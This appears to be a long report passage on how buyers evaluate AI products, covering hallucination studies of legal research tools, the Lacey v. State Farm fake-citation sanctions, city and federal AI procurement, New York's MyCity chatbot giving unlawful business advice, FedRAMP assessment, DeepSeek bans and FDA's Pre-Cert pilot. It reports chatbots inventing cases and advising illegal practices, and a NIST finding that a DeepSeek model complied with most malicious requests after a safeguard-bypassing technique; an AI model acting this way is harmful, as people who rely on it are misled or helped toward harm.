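| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

For comparison, the researchers tested GPT-4, then a leading general-purpose model from OpenAI, without access to any database. It hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. But the two Thomson Reuters tools did better partly because they gave fewer complete answers. When they did answer, they were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4.

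Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake. A reasoning error contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinated answers, and poor retrieval to only 20%. One answer had the Nebraska Supreme Court reversing a US Supreme Court decision, which is impossible. Most of the mistakes therefore came from the new language model, and few from the database that lawyers had good reason to trust. Lexis+ AI showed the opposite pattern, with poor retrieval contributing to 47% of its hallucinated answers and reasoning errors to 28%.

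The questions were deliberately hard, and Magesh and colleagues warn that their rates aren't estimates of how often the tools fail in everyday use. They also noticed that the tools' answers changed during the study. The results are strong evidence against the claim that RAG had solved the problem in 2024, but much weaker evidence about the products on sale today.

### Which product was tested

The first version of the study, in May 2024, included only one Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI, and left out Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Ask Practical Law AI draws on guides written by the company's own lawyers rather than on cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters objected on its blog, Legal Current, that it had not built this tool for primary law research and had designed it to decline unrelated questions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*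 (2024) added that the study had quoted the "nearly zero" claim without acknowledging that it was about AI-Assisted Research.

These are fair criticisms, and the tool's narrow sources explain much of its 62% incomplete rate. But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' three requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, so they couldn't check the advertised accuracy of a product that law firms could already buy. Thomson Reuters says it gave them access in the days before publication, after they offered it an advance look at the paper. The researchers say access came after the first release.

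LexisNexis used the first version of the Stanford study as advertising. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company told customers that its product significantly outperformed its rival's. The study had also found that more than one in six of Lexis+ AI's answers were false or misleading.

In late May, the researchers tested AI-Assisted Research, which Thomson Reuters had called the right tool for the work. It hallucinated about twice as often as the tool the company had called the wrong one. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reported that Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, replied that internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it". He also thanked the researchers and offered to work with them on benchmarks, according to TaxProf Blog.

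The 90% and 42% figures could both be right if customers mostly ask easier questions. Suppose the tool gets every easy question right and 42% of the hard ones. It would reach 90% overall only if hard questions made up at most about 17% of the total. That is possible, but outsiders can't check because only Thomson Reuters knows what its customers ask. Lawyers may need the most help with the hard questions.

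### Who takes part in comparisons

In February 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of legal AI products on seven tasks, such as summarising documents. Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four, and it beat the lawyer baseline in each, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI from every task except legal research, which Vals AI postponed to a later report.

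Vals AI's later report, published in October 2025, included neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis. It tested ChatGPT and three legal products from younger companies: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that spokespeople for Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis said they had not opted in but gave no reason. A third large vendor, vLex, agreed to take part and then withdrew before publication.

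When Vals AI tested legal AI products, its terms allowed any vendor to withdraw its product before the results came out, so vendors with bad scores could keep them private. The published scores are therefore weak evidence about the typical legal AI product. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer, though the graders didn't know which product had written which answer.

On 200 questions from large law firms, the participating legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 71%. The legal products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. That supports the idea that a specialised database has some value, but these databases belonged to companies founded between 2017 and 2023, which had far less of a reputation than the two incumbents.

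According to Yoon Sup Choi, IBM was reluctant to run a trial of Watson for Oncology because it had more to lose than to gain. The same may be true of established legal research companies, while little-known ones can win customers with a good score. The established companies may also have objected to the method itself, which used single questions with no follow-up.

Afane and colleagues did not need an invitation from the incumbents to test their tools. They asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law, using features that the companies advertised for surveys of all 50 states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Westlaw's tool answered yes too often, with 596 apparent false positives, while Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the answer key. Half of Lexis+ AI's answers also changed when the researchers asked 24 of the questions about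 three states at a time instead of all 50.

STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build, scored 83%. The researchers then found that government lawyers had left many provisions out of the answer key, and correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. They didn't fully correct the scores for Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, so comparing those scores with the 92% is unfair. But a full correction probably wouldn't close the gap, because in a partial check only 5 of 47 apparent false positives from Westlaw and 3 of 8 from Lexis+ AI were correct.

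Westlaw's figures of 42% in 2024 and 58% in 2026 don't show an improvement, because the questions and the products were different. General models have improved. By October 2026, the best score on Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a set of legal reasoning tasks, was 88.56%, and the best on its *Immigration Bench* was 75.44%. A law firm can't assume that a research product has improved too, because the product's accuracy also depends on which documents it retrieves and which model its vendor has chosen.

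Vendors have begun to publish their own tests. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, describes experienced attorneys reviewing CoCounsel on 50 complex tasks. He argues sensibly that tests should resemble real legal work, but he is a Thomson Reuters vice president and the tasks come from the company's own benchmark. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that independent studies appear slowly while the products change fast. These studies also measure different tasks.

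### *Lacey v. State Farm*

In April 2025, lawyers for Jackie Lacey, who was suing the insurer State Farm, filed a ten-page brief arguing that the company should hand over documents. The brief went to Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge the court had appointed as special master to handle such disputes. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist. The May 2025 order from the federal district court for central California includes sworn statements from the lawyers explaining how this happened.

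Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for another trial when he wrote an outline with the help of CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI and Google's Gemini. He had recently encountered CoCounsel in a training session at his firm. He sent the outline to K&L Gates, the other firm on the case, without mentioning that he had used AI. Lawyers there used it in the brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations.

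K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using CoCounsel and similar products until they had completed training specific to each tool. This did not protect against AI research emailed by a respected colleague. Keech wrote that, given his long experience with Copeland and his firm, "I did not doubt the accuracy of any of those citations". The lawyers were relying on each other's reputations as well as on the developers'.

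When Wilner asked about two citations he couldn't verify, the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief the same day, with about half a dozen AI errors still in it and no mention of AI. He concluded that the two firms had together acted recklessly, in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He cited the undisclosed use of AI, the failure to check the first brief and, perhaps worst, the second filing.

Wilner threw out the briefs and refused the request for documents, so Lacey lost the dispute because of her lawyers' mistake. He also ordered the firms to pay $31,100, of which $26,100 was for his own fees and $5,000 went towards State Farm's legal costs. He didn't penalise any individual lawyer because he found their apologies sincere. Some of the invented quotations had stated the law more or less correctly, but he thought this was a weak excuse. The false citations had initially persuaded him,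 and he had nearly put them in a judicial order. He wanted a penalty strong enough to deter other lawyers.

Copeland had used three tools, one of them a general chatbot, and said he couldn't tell whether a tool had made the errors or he had made them while copying his notes. The case therefore doesn't prove that established research tools invent cases, though lawyers sometimes cite it as proof, and it is little help to a firm deciding which product to avoid. Klein and Leffler's argument for trusting a seller assumes that customers can trace a failure to whoever caused it. Here the firms paid for the failure, and nobody established whether any vendor was responsible.

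### Limits on published tests

Vendors control whether outside researchers can access a product to test it. Thomson Reuters initially sold AI-Assisted Research to law firms without making it generally available for research. Magesh and colleagues at Stanford cite LexisNexis terms of service that prohibit programmatic access, so a researcher can't use a script to submit questions. This makes large tests laborious, though it doesn't forbid publishing results. The Stanford team pasted its questions into each tool by hand, which is one reason it used only 202.

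A law firm that already has a subscription can more easily run a small test for its own use, although it should read its contract before automating the questions or sharing the results.

### How a firm could run its own test

The firm could start with 100 questions that its lawyers have researched for past clients, with confidential details removed. Before anyone runs the tool, a lawyer writes down the right answer to each question and the authorities that support it. The set should include the firm's usual kinds of work, some questions on which the law has recently changed, and a few that rest on a false assumption.

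Two lawyers then grade each answer without knowing which product wrote it. They should record separately whether the answer is right, whether each cited source supports it and how long the checking took. If checking takes as long as the original research, even an accurate tool may save no time. When a tool's answer differs from the answer key, someone should look up the law again, because the key may be wrong, as it was in the unemployment insurance study. Asking some questions twice in different ways would also help, because Lexis+ AI often changed its answers.

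A test of 100 questions gives only a rough error rate. If a tool hallucinates on 17 of them, its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 26%. Such a test can distinguish a tool that fails on a sixth of questions from one that fails on a third, which was the gap between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw in 2024. If two tools differ by only a few points, the test is too small to show which is better, and a firm could reasonably choose on price or convenience.

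## Chatbots and other AI bought by US governments

City governments often can't test AI systems before they buy them, because many vendors give them access only after they sign a contract. Cities also acquire AI in ways that bypass the staff who might ask for evidence. Federal agencies have more bargaining power and can buy the best-known chatbots very cheaply, but they have struggled with testing too.

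### How cities buy AI

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities couldn't build AI themselves, so they depended on what vendors sold.

A formal purchase usually had six steps, though not every city followed all of them. The city worked out what it needed and published a request for proposals. Vendors sent detailed replies, and staff scored them and chose a winner. The city and the vendor then negotiated a contract, which in some cities the council had to approve. After that, the city had to oversee the vendor's work.

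In one city, a panel of ten employees scored each proposal on criteria such as the project plan and the qualifications of the vendor's team, then invited the top three vendors to give live demonstrations. A demonstration can show that a system is easy to use, but the vendor probably chooses the examples, so the panel learns little about how often the system is wrong.

The cities' usual software reviews covered security, ease of use and compatibility with existing systems. Reviewers tended to assume that software did what it was programmed to do, and rarely asked whether it worked. This approach may be good enough for a payroll system, but a chatbot can run as designed and still give a false answer.

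Many purchases skipped most of these steps. Employees could buy cheap tools with a government purchasing card, sign up for free ones such as ChatGPT, or accept donations. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing technology as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also used piggyback contracts, often without adding their own terms about AI. Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI in these ways. But they interviewed people rather than counting purchases, and they found the cities through professional contacts, so the true share could be quite different.

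A city procurement director said that spending limits exist to focus attention on the riskiest projects, which the city identifies by price. This makes sense for construction, but the price of an AI tool is a poor measure of the harm it can do. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

The study doesn't show how much developers' reputations mattered. Cost clearly mattered, since several employees recalled rejecting AI systems as too expensive. An employee who signs up for ChatGPT may trust OpenAI, or may just want a free tool that doesn't need anyone's approval.

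One team described in the interviews bought a chatbot service without considering that it might make things up. Inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. Vendors generally didn't volunteer basic information about their systems, so a buyer who didn't ask about errors was unlikely to hear about them.

Another city bought a system that detects gunshots. Hana, an IT analyst (all the names are pseudonyms), wanted to check that it was still effective, but the vendor neither shared performance evaluations nor explained how to assess it, so her department had to invent its own measures. This is difficult because, although officers can look for shell casings after an alert, measuring the system's sensitivity also requires finding out about the shots it missed.

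Hana was one of four interviewees who had evaluated systems themselves. Seven thought the vendor should monitor performance. The vendor knows its system best, but it has a reason not to report bad results.

Rebecca, an IT director, asked a vendor for basic information about its model's performance and was told the information was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under her city's policy, which also required a review before any AI purchase, so she turned the vendor down. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even when the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

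Performance figures from vendors didn't always help buyers. Jennifer, who managed a privacy programme, said her department asked for these figures but didn't know which ones were good enough. Vendors also tested their systems on their own private data, so buyers couldn't fairly compare figures from different vendors.

### New York's business chatbot

In September 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation built it on Microsoft's cloud AI service as part of MyCity, a large overhaul of online services that relied heavily on contractors. The city promised business owners "trusted information" in a press release quoted by The Markup (2024), a news outlet that investigates technology.

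It isn't clear whether Microsoft's reputation influenced the city's choice. Business owners probably relied on the city's own reputation, because they found the chatbot on an official website.

Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, tested the chatbot in 2024. It told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords that they could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, and shops that they could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). All of this was bad legal advice. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. Fortune (2024) reported that it said a restaurant could serve cheese that a rat had bitten. Most people would see that this answer is absurd, but a new employer who asks about tips may not know that the answer is wrong.

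Microsoft said it was working with city staff to make the answers accurate and base them on official documents. Then-mayor Eric Adams defended the launch, saying "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done". Members of the public do find errors that developers miss, but people using this chatbot could break the law by following its advice, and the city had told them to trust it. The city later added a warning not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice, though business owners were using the chatbot to find out what the law required.

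The New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, examined the MyCity chatbot in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When auditors asked the chatbot about business waste, it replied that it had no information, but it gave a detailed answer when they asked the same question again. Changing "NYC" to "nyc" could also change the response.

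The technology office said the chatbot was more than 95% accurate. The auditors replied that the office had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of prompts it had recorded, instead of the number of questions people had asked. If people ask 100 questions, the office records 90 of them, and 86 of the answers are accurate, the office's method gives 96% and the auditors' gives 86%. For August 2025, the auditors' method gave weekly rates of 84.8% to 92.7%. These figures still relied on the office's own grading, and the office reported no inconsistent answers that month, although the auditors had easily found some.

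The two sides also disagreed about user feedback. In July and August 2025, users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers thumbs up or down. The auditors reported the 50 negative ratings as 71% dissatisfaction, and the office reported them as about 2.25% of all responses. Neither figure is a good estimate of the error rate, because people with a complaint may be more likely to leave a rating, and people who believe a wrong answer have no reason to complain.

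When the auditors asked about testing, the office gave them a one-page summary of a test from 2023. The summary was too brief to show whether anyone had checked for wrong or inconsistent answers. The office said it did test the chatbot, including by trying to make it fail, and it rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations.

The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, announced in January 2026 that he would close the chatbot, which he called "functionally unusable". He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The Markup couldn't determine its running costs, but building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000. By 4 February the city had taken it down. A member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporters' findings and suggested cutting the chatbot as a possible way to save money. The city therefore seems to have closed it because of journalists' tests and a budget gap,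 rather than its own evaluation.

The problem may go beyond one chatbot. In August 2026, State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli reported that the city had only partly carried out his office's 2023 recommendations on AI use, according to *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (McDonough, 2026).

### ChatGPT for a dollar

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use. In August 2025, under its OneGov programme, it made agreements that let each agency buy a year of OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude for $1, or Google's Gemini for $0.47. GSA's announcement of the ChatGPT agreement called the technology "best-in-class" and promised training for federal employees, but it didn't mention any test.

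A GSA official said in May 2026 that agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made AI tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*. Many of those people may never have used the tools. OpenAI reported more than a million users, but that number included state and local governments. These figures make it plausible that millions of federal employees used one of the three chatbots, but they don't establish it.

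The OneGov orders are weak evidence that agencies trusted the developers, because an agency might try almost any chatbot for $1. Paying millions of dollars would have shown some confidence. Reputation may have mattered more when GSA decided whom to deal with, although GSA also invited other American AI companies to make similar offers.

There is a good argument for such cheap access. GSA said when it announced the follow-on terms that agencies had wanted to try the technology before committing to a long purchasing process. Staff may also use AI whether or not their employer provides it. In a survey cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using tools their organisation hadn't approved. But a trial produces evidence of accuracy only if someone checks the answers. Doctors with AI scribes overestimated how much time they had saved, and civil servants could make the same mistake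 about chatbots.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on government purchasing at George Washington University, worries about what happens when the discount ends. She told a webinar that most people stay with a tool because moving is "such a pain", and that she would weep if she had to delete the Claude account that holds her projects. If agencies come to depend on a chatbot in this way, they lose bargaining power just as the price rises.

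Klein and Leffler's incentive to be honest is strong for a developer that charges $1, because nearly all its revenue depends on what agencies buy next. It is weaker if agencies will renew even when the product disappoints them.

Ask Sage, another company selling AI to the government, protested the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements. It argued that they broke commercial pricing rules, locked agencies in and undermined competition, and it raised security concerns. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on contract disputes, dismissed the protests, according to Washington Technology's *GAO dismisses protests challenging GSA's $1 Gen AI pacts*. GSA had made the agreements by modifying an existing contract with a reseller, Carahsoft. GAO said it had no authority over such modifications, and that Ask Sage couldn't protest because it wasn't a potential bidder for that contract. GAO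 never examined Ask Sage's arguments, so the dismissals don't show that the agreements were fair or the products secure.

OpenAI's follow-on terms were due to take effect on 1 October 2026 and last 27 months. Agencies pay for what they use, at half OpenAI's usual rates, with no minimum order. Their spending should now be better evidence of whether they find ChatGPT useful, but it still won't show whether its answers are right. State and local governments can also use the agreement, and a city that does may again skip the steps where it would have asked about accuracy.

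GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion. That figure presumably compares the discounted prices with ordinary ones, though agencies might never have bought as much at ordinary prices. It also doesn't measure what agencies gained from using the tools.

### What federal agencies tested

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examines 13 AI purchases by four agencies in depth. GAO chose them to cover different kinds of AI and contract, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common any problem is. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed had trouble working out how to test AI before and after signing a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards, said that well-defined tests for all AI don't yet exist because the systems vary so much.

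GSA itself puts leading models through a set of performance tests, and it runs a platform called USAi through which agencies can use several companies' models. Officials told GAO that they need repeated tests to judge whether new versions justify their often much higher prices, and that they were running reliability tests before awarding multiyear contracts. GAO gives no results, and it doesn't report that this testing came before the $1 agreements. A general test also can't show whether a chatbot gives correct advice about a particular agency's rules.

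The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had the same problem as cities that use piggyback contracts. It wanted generative AI to help write plans for reducing the damage from natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. This limited the AI terms it could add, so it couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award. FEMA seems to have made this choice more for speed than out of trust in the vendor.

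FEMA also bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that it had difficulty distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record of what they said, and FEMA extended its use of the vendor by 12 months. By February 2026 FEMA had retired both systems.

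The Department of Veterans Affairs tried a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. Officials dropped it in January 2023, before it entered full use, because it didn't improve enough on what they already had to justify the extra cost. They didn't write down what they had learned, even though the department was buying other AI for suicide prevention.

None of the four agencies systematically collected such lessons. This makes a vendor's reputation less useful, because in the economists' models reputation depends on bad news reaching other buyers. If FEMA's staff discover a weakness and don't record it, even another office in FEMA may buy the same system without knowing about it. All four agencies agreed to GAO's recommendation to start collecting and sharing lessons.

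Early contracts for Maven, a military programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images, had no clear requirements, so officials couldn't hold vendors to account. Officials later improved on this by giving several vendors small contracts and testing their systems before committing to larger purchases. Cities that can't get access to a system without a contract could do something similar, if they can persuade vendors to accept a small one.

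A GSA official gave GAO another reason for caution about well-known names, comparing today's AI companies to the search engines of the early 2000s. The official warned agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, both famous before Google overtook them.

### What the rules now require

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. It issued its current guidance on buying AI, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memo M-25-22), in April 2025, four months before the $1 agreements. In it, OMB tells agencies to buy effective and trustworthy AI quickly and at a reasonable cost.

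Accounts of the memo differ on how firmly it calls for testing. In GAO's table of the memo's contents, agencies "are encouraged to" test before a contract, whereas they "should" research the market and oversee the system afterwards. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, a legal summary, describes the memo as requiring contracts to include terms on checking performance and testing before the award. An agency could perhaps satisfy both readings with a contract that mentions testing, even if it did little testing itself.

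Under the memo, an independent evaluation should use test data that is as similar as possible to what the system will meet in use, and the vendor should have no access to that data. A vendor that has seen the questions can prepare its system for them, and a good score is then weak evidence of how the system will handle new cases. The memo doesn't apply to cities, but the New York chatbot would have benefited from such a test, for example with 200 real questions from business owners and answers checked by the city's lawyers.

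Agencies must do more for "high-impact" AI, which OMB defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights or safety. They should identify such uses early and test and monitor them more. This is better than the cities' spending limits because scrutiny depends on what the system does rather than on its price. A $1 chatbot that helps decide benefit claims would need more testing than an expensive one that drafts newsletters.

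In October 2026 GSA added its own contract clause on AI, mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a language model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other qualities, and may suspend its use at any time. The contractor has seven days to report any significant change that makes outputs more biased or less truthful, weakens safeguards or reduces performance.

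The clause gives agencies a right to test. The city employees who couldn't get basic information from vendors would have welcomed that right. But Will doesn't describe any duty to test, and an agency without the staff to do it may never use the right. The seven-day notice also depends on the contractor recognizing that a change has made the model worse. An update could improve a model's average performance but make it worse at one agency's work, and only that agency might be able to find out.

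The clause also lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a contentious phrase, and requires contractors to provide certain documentation and testing methods on request. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says governments should evaluate models for bias. But she worries that officials could use a vague phrase to reject companies whose models produce content they dislike. A test is much less useful to a buyer if nobody can say in advance what counts as failing.

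### When the vendor pays the assessor

Agencies that lack the staff to test a product can rely on an outside assessor. The federal government has long done this for cloud computing, where it checks security rather than the accuracy of AI. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, reviews a cloud product once so that agencies don't each repeat the work. Before that review, the product's maker hires and pays an accredited private firm to examine the product.

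An assessor in this position has to protect its reputation with both the government and the companies it assesses. It may lose its accreditation if the government doesn't consider it competent, but it also needs companies to hire it, and they may prefer a firm that doesn't cause trouble. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the assessor's future sales depend on those companies, while the agencies that rely on its report pay it nothing.

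ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, described in March 2026 how this worked with GCC High, a set of Microsoft cloud services for sensitive government data. FedRAMP began its review in April 2020, after the Justice Department had approved the product and started using it. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, the two firms Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they couldn't get enough information from the company to assess the product properly. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence because it knew they might not want to put them in reports for paying clients.

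Kratos disputes this account. It stood by its assessment and said that it would never approve a product it couldn't fully vet and that Microsoft had supplied all the required diagrams. Microsoft said it had been open throughout. GSA, which runs FedRAMP, said the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards, and that assessors should report problems formally. ProPublica relied partly on unnamed sources for the private conversations, but FedRAMP encouraged confidential feedback, which suggests that it didn't expect the official reports to be complete.

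FedRAMP's own reviewers had asked Microsoft for diagrams showing how it encrypted data moving between servers. In October 2023, after 480 hours of review, they ended the process because they still didn't have the diagrams. Microsoft blamed the lack of a standard format. Its representative, John Bergin, also argued that because FedRAMP had approved the assessors, it should accept their findings or take its complaints to them. That is a reasonable argument about the division of responsibility, but it doesn't show that the assessment was sound.

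A new team restarted the review in 2024 and also reported a "lack of confidence" in judging the system's security. FedRAMP authorised it anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks. An internal summary explained that refusing would affect agencies already using the product. They had adopted it during the review, and some had taken the Justice Department's approval as a sign that it met federal standards. The number of government customers therefore helped secure the authorisation, although many had relied on someone else's review.

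GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information to judge the risk themselves, though a government buyer might now see FedRAMP authorisation as a guarantee of security. Many agencies don't have the staff to judge the risk. Authorisation of a cloud service is also no evidence that a chatbot running on it gives correct answers.

In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, Dudley (2026) compares the cheap AI agreements with an earlier "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government, and warns that such offers are not really free. The conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor could also recur with AI, since several frontier developers have agreed to hire outside auditors. The conflict would be weaker if the government or a common fund chose and paid the assessor, though the assessor would still need enough access to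 do the work.

### Governments that barred DeepSeek

Governments have also rejected AI because of who made it. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its chatbot app quickly became popular in the United States. Texas banned the app from state government devices on 31 January. Australia's federal government barred DeepSeek's products from its systems on 4 February, and New York State banned the app from its devices on 10 February.

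The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published the main official US evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, eight months after the Texas ban. It found that the three DeepSeek models it tested generally performed worse than the American models used for comparison and were easier to manipulate. When evaluators used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

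The governments couldn't have based their bans on these results, but the bans may still have been reasonable. Their main stated concern was security, including what might happen to users' data. DeepSeek's privacy policy said the company stored data in China, where the authorities can require companies to help them. A government could learn this without testing the model, and the model's accuracy had no bearing on it. A developer's identity and location are direct evidence about who might get access to data, but only indirect evidence about whether a chatbot's answers are correct.

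The data argument applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service. DeepSeek also published its models for anyone to download, and an agency that ran one on its own computers wouldn't have to send DeepSeek any data. For that use, the September results on performance and manipulation are much more relevant than the company's privacy policy.

The comparison models in the evaluation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots federal agencies had been able to buy for $1 since August.

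## The US plan to certify software developers instead of products

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease. It normally reviews one product at a time, but in 2017 it began to explore an alternative called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. A developer that FDA judged excellent would face a lighter review of each product, and some of its products would need no review before sale. FDA ended the Pre-Cert pilot in 2022. It lacked the legal authority to run the scheme, and it had found that a good opinion of the developer couldn't always replace evidence about the product.

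### Why FDA wanted to judge developers

Makers of physical devices typically change them every few months or years, while software developers may release changes every few weeks. In its working plan for the scheme, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), FDA argued that its rules for hardware could keep better software from patients. Scott Gottlieb, then FDA's commissioner, described an approach that "trusts the excellence of organizations" but keeps checking their products, according to Health Data Management's *FDA unveils working model for software precertification program*.

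More than 100 companies expressed interest in the pilot, and FDA chose nine: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It kept the number below ten because a US agency generally needs approval from the White House's budget office before asking ten or more people or companies the same questions.

### The four proposed steps

The first step was a two-to-five-day "excellence appraisal" of the company. Appraisers would talk to technical and clinical staff and look at how the company had handled a sample of its products. They would judge the company on product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and "proactive culture", which meant looking for problems and learning from them. A company with a limited track record could reach Level 1, and one with a proven record could reach Level 2.

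The second step was to work out how risky each product was. FDA planned to use an international scale from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), which depends on how ill the patient is and how much the software influences the decision:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
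| Not serious | II | I | I |

A company at Level 1 could sell certain lower-risk software without any review before sale, and a company at Level 2 could also sell certain moderate-risk software this way.

Other products would go to the third step, a streamlined review. FDA would already have the information from the appraisal, so the company would not have to submit it again for every product. In the fourth step, monitoring after release, the company would track measures such as complaints and defects and send FDA regular summaries, which the agency did not intend to publish.

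This kind of appraisal is better evidence than reputation alone, because appraisers see how a company works, which its customers usually don't. But the plan still relied on reputation in places. It described Level 2 companies as having "extensive experience in delivering software products", without clearly requiring that those products be medical. A firm's record with one kind of software may be poor evidence about another, as hospitals found with Epic's sepsis model.

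Companies could also choose which business unit to put forward and which measures best showed its performance. FDA's examples included the number of critical defects, user retention, and the balance of positive and negative comments after a new feature. The last two are poor evidence that a diagnostic tool is accurate. If a company moved into a new area of medicine, FDA might require only a shortened appraisal or a check of its documents.

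### What critics said

Three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, wrote to the FDA about the pilot in October 2018. According to MedTech Dive, they objected to its focus on software development standards and post-release data as a way to shorten or remove the review before sale. They also asked which laws allowed the FDA to do this.

In a later letter, the senators questioned whether FDA could legally base the pilot on an existing route for new kinds of device. Health Data Management's *Senators voice concerns with FDA software precertification program* reports their further concern that companies would send FDA their analyses of how products performed but not the raw data. This is a serious weakness in a scheme that replaces checks before sale with checks afterwards. A company that misclassified its errors could send FDA a reassuring summary in good faith,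 and FDA would have no way to notice the mistake.

*Learning From Experience and Finding the Right Balance*, a paper on digital health governance, notes that the programme's participants included smaller companies and nonprofits, but that the selection favoured large corporations. It argues that such programmes should give priority to small and medium-sized firms, which produce many of the innovations. Small firms also have the most to gain from an appraisal, since they can't rely on a famous name.

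### What the pilot found

The FDA tested the Pre-Cert approach in two ways. Its staff went back to software they had already reviewed and tried replacing some of the usual documents with the results of an appraisal of the developer. For new products from volunteers, they compared the ordinary review with a "mock" Pre-Cert file, which did not affect whether the product reached the market.

FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), describes several practical problems. Reviewers could work with a short statement that a company was precertified or with a full account of its appraisal, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. FDA had also begun the appraisals without fixed criteria, because it didn't want to constrain the design too early. As a result, the findings were too vague to support decisions about products.

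FDA thought it could sensibly review some information about a company once, such as how it tests code and tracks defects, because it applies to many of the company's products. But its most important finding was that appraisals "would not be sufficient" to replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, though this wording leaves room for exceptions. Even for low-risk devices, FDA said it needed to do more work before it could identify any for which an appraisal alone would be enough.

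Neither test compared companies' appraisals with how well their products later performed. The pilot therefore couldn't confirm the assumption behind the scheme, that developers FDA judged excellent made better products.

The pilot also had legal problems. Congress had never created a precertification route, so FDA had to fit the pilot into the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of device with nothing comparable on the market. Few of the nine participating companies' products qualified. Any special requirements FDA set for a participant's device would also have applied to comparable devices from companies it had never appraised. FDA also couldn't require participants to provide more information, though they volunteered a good deal.

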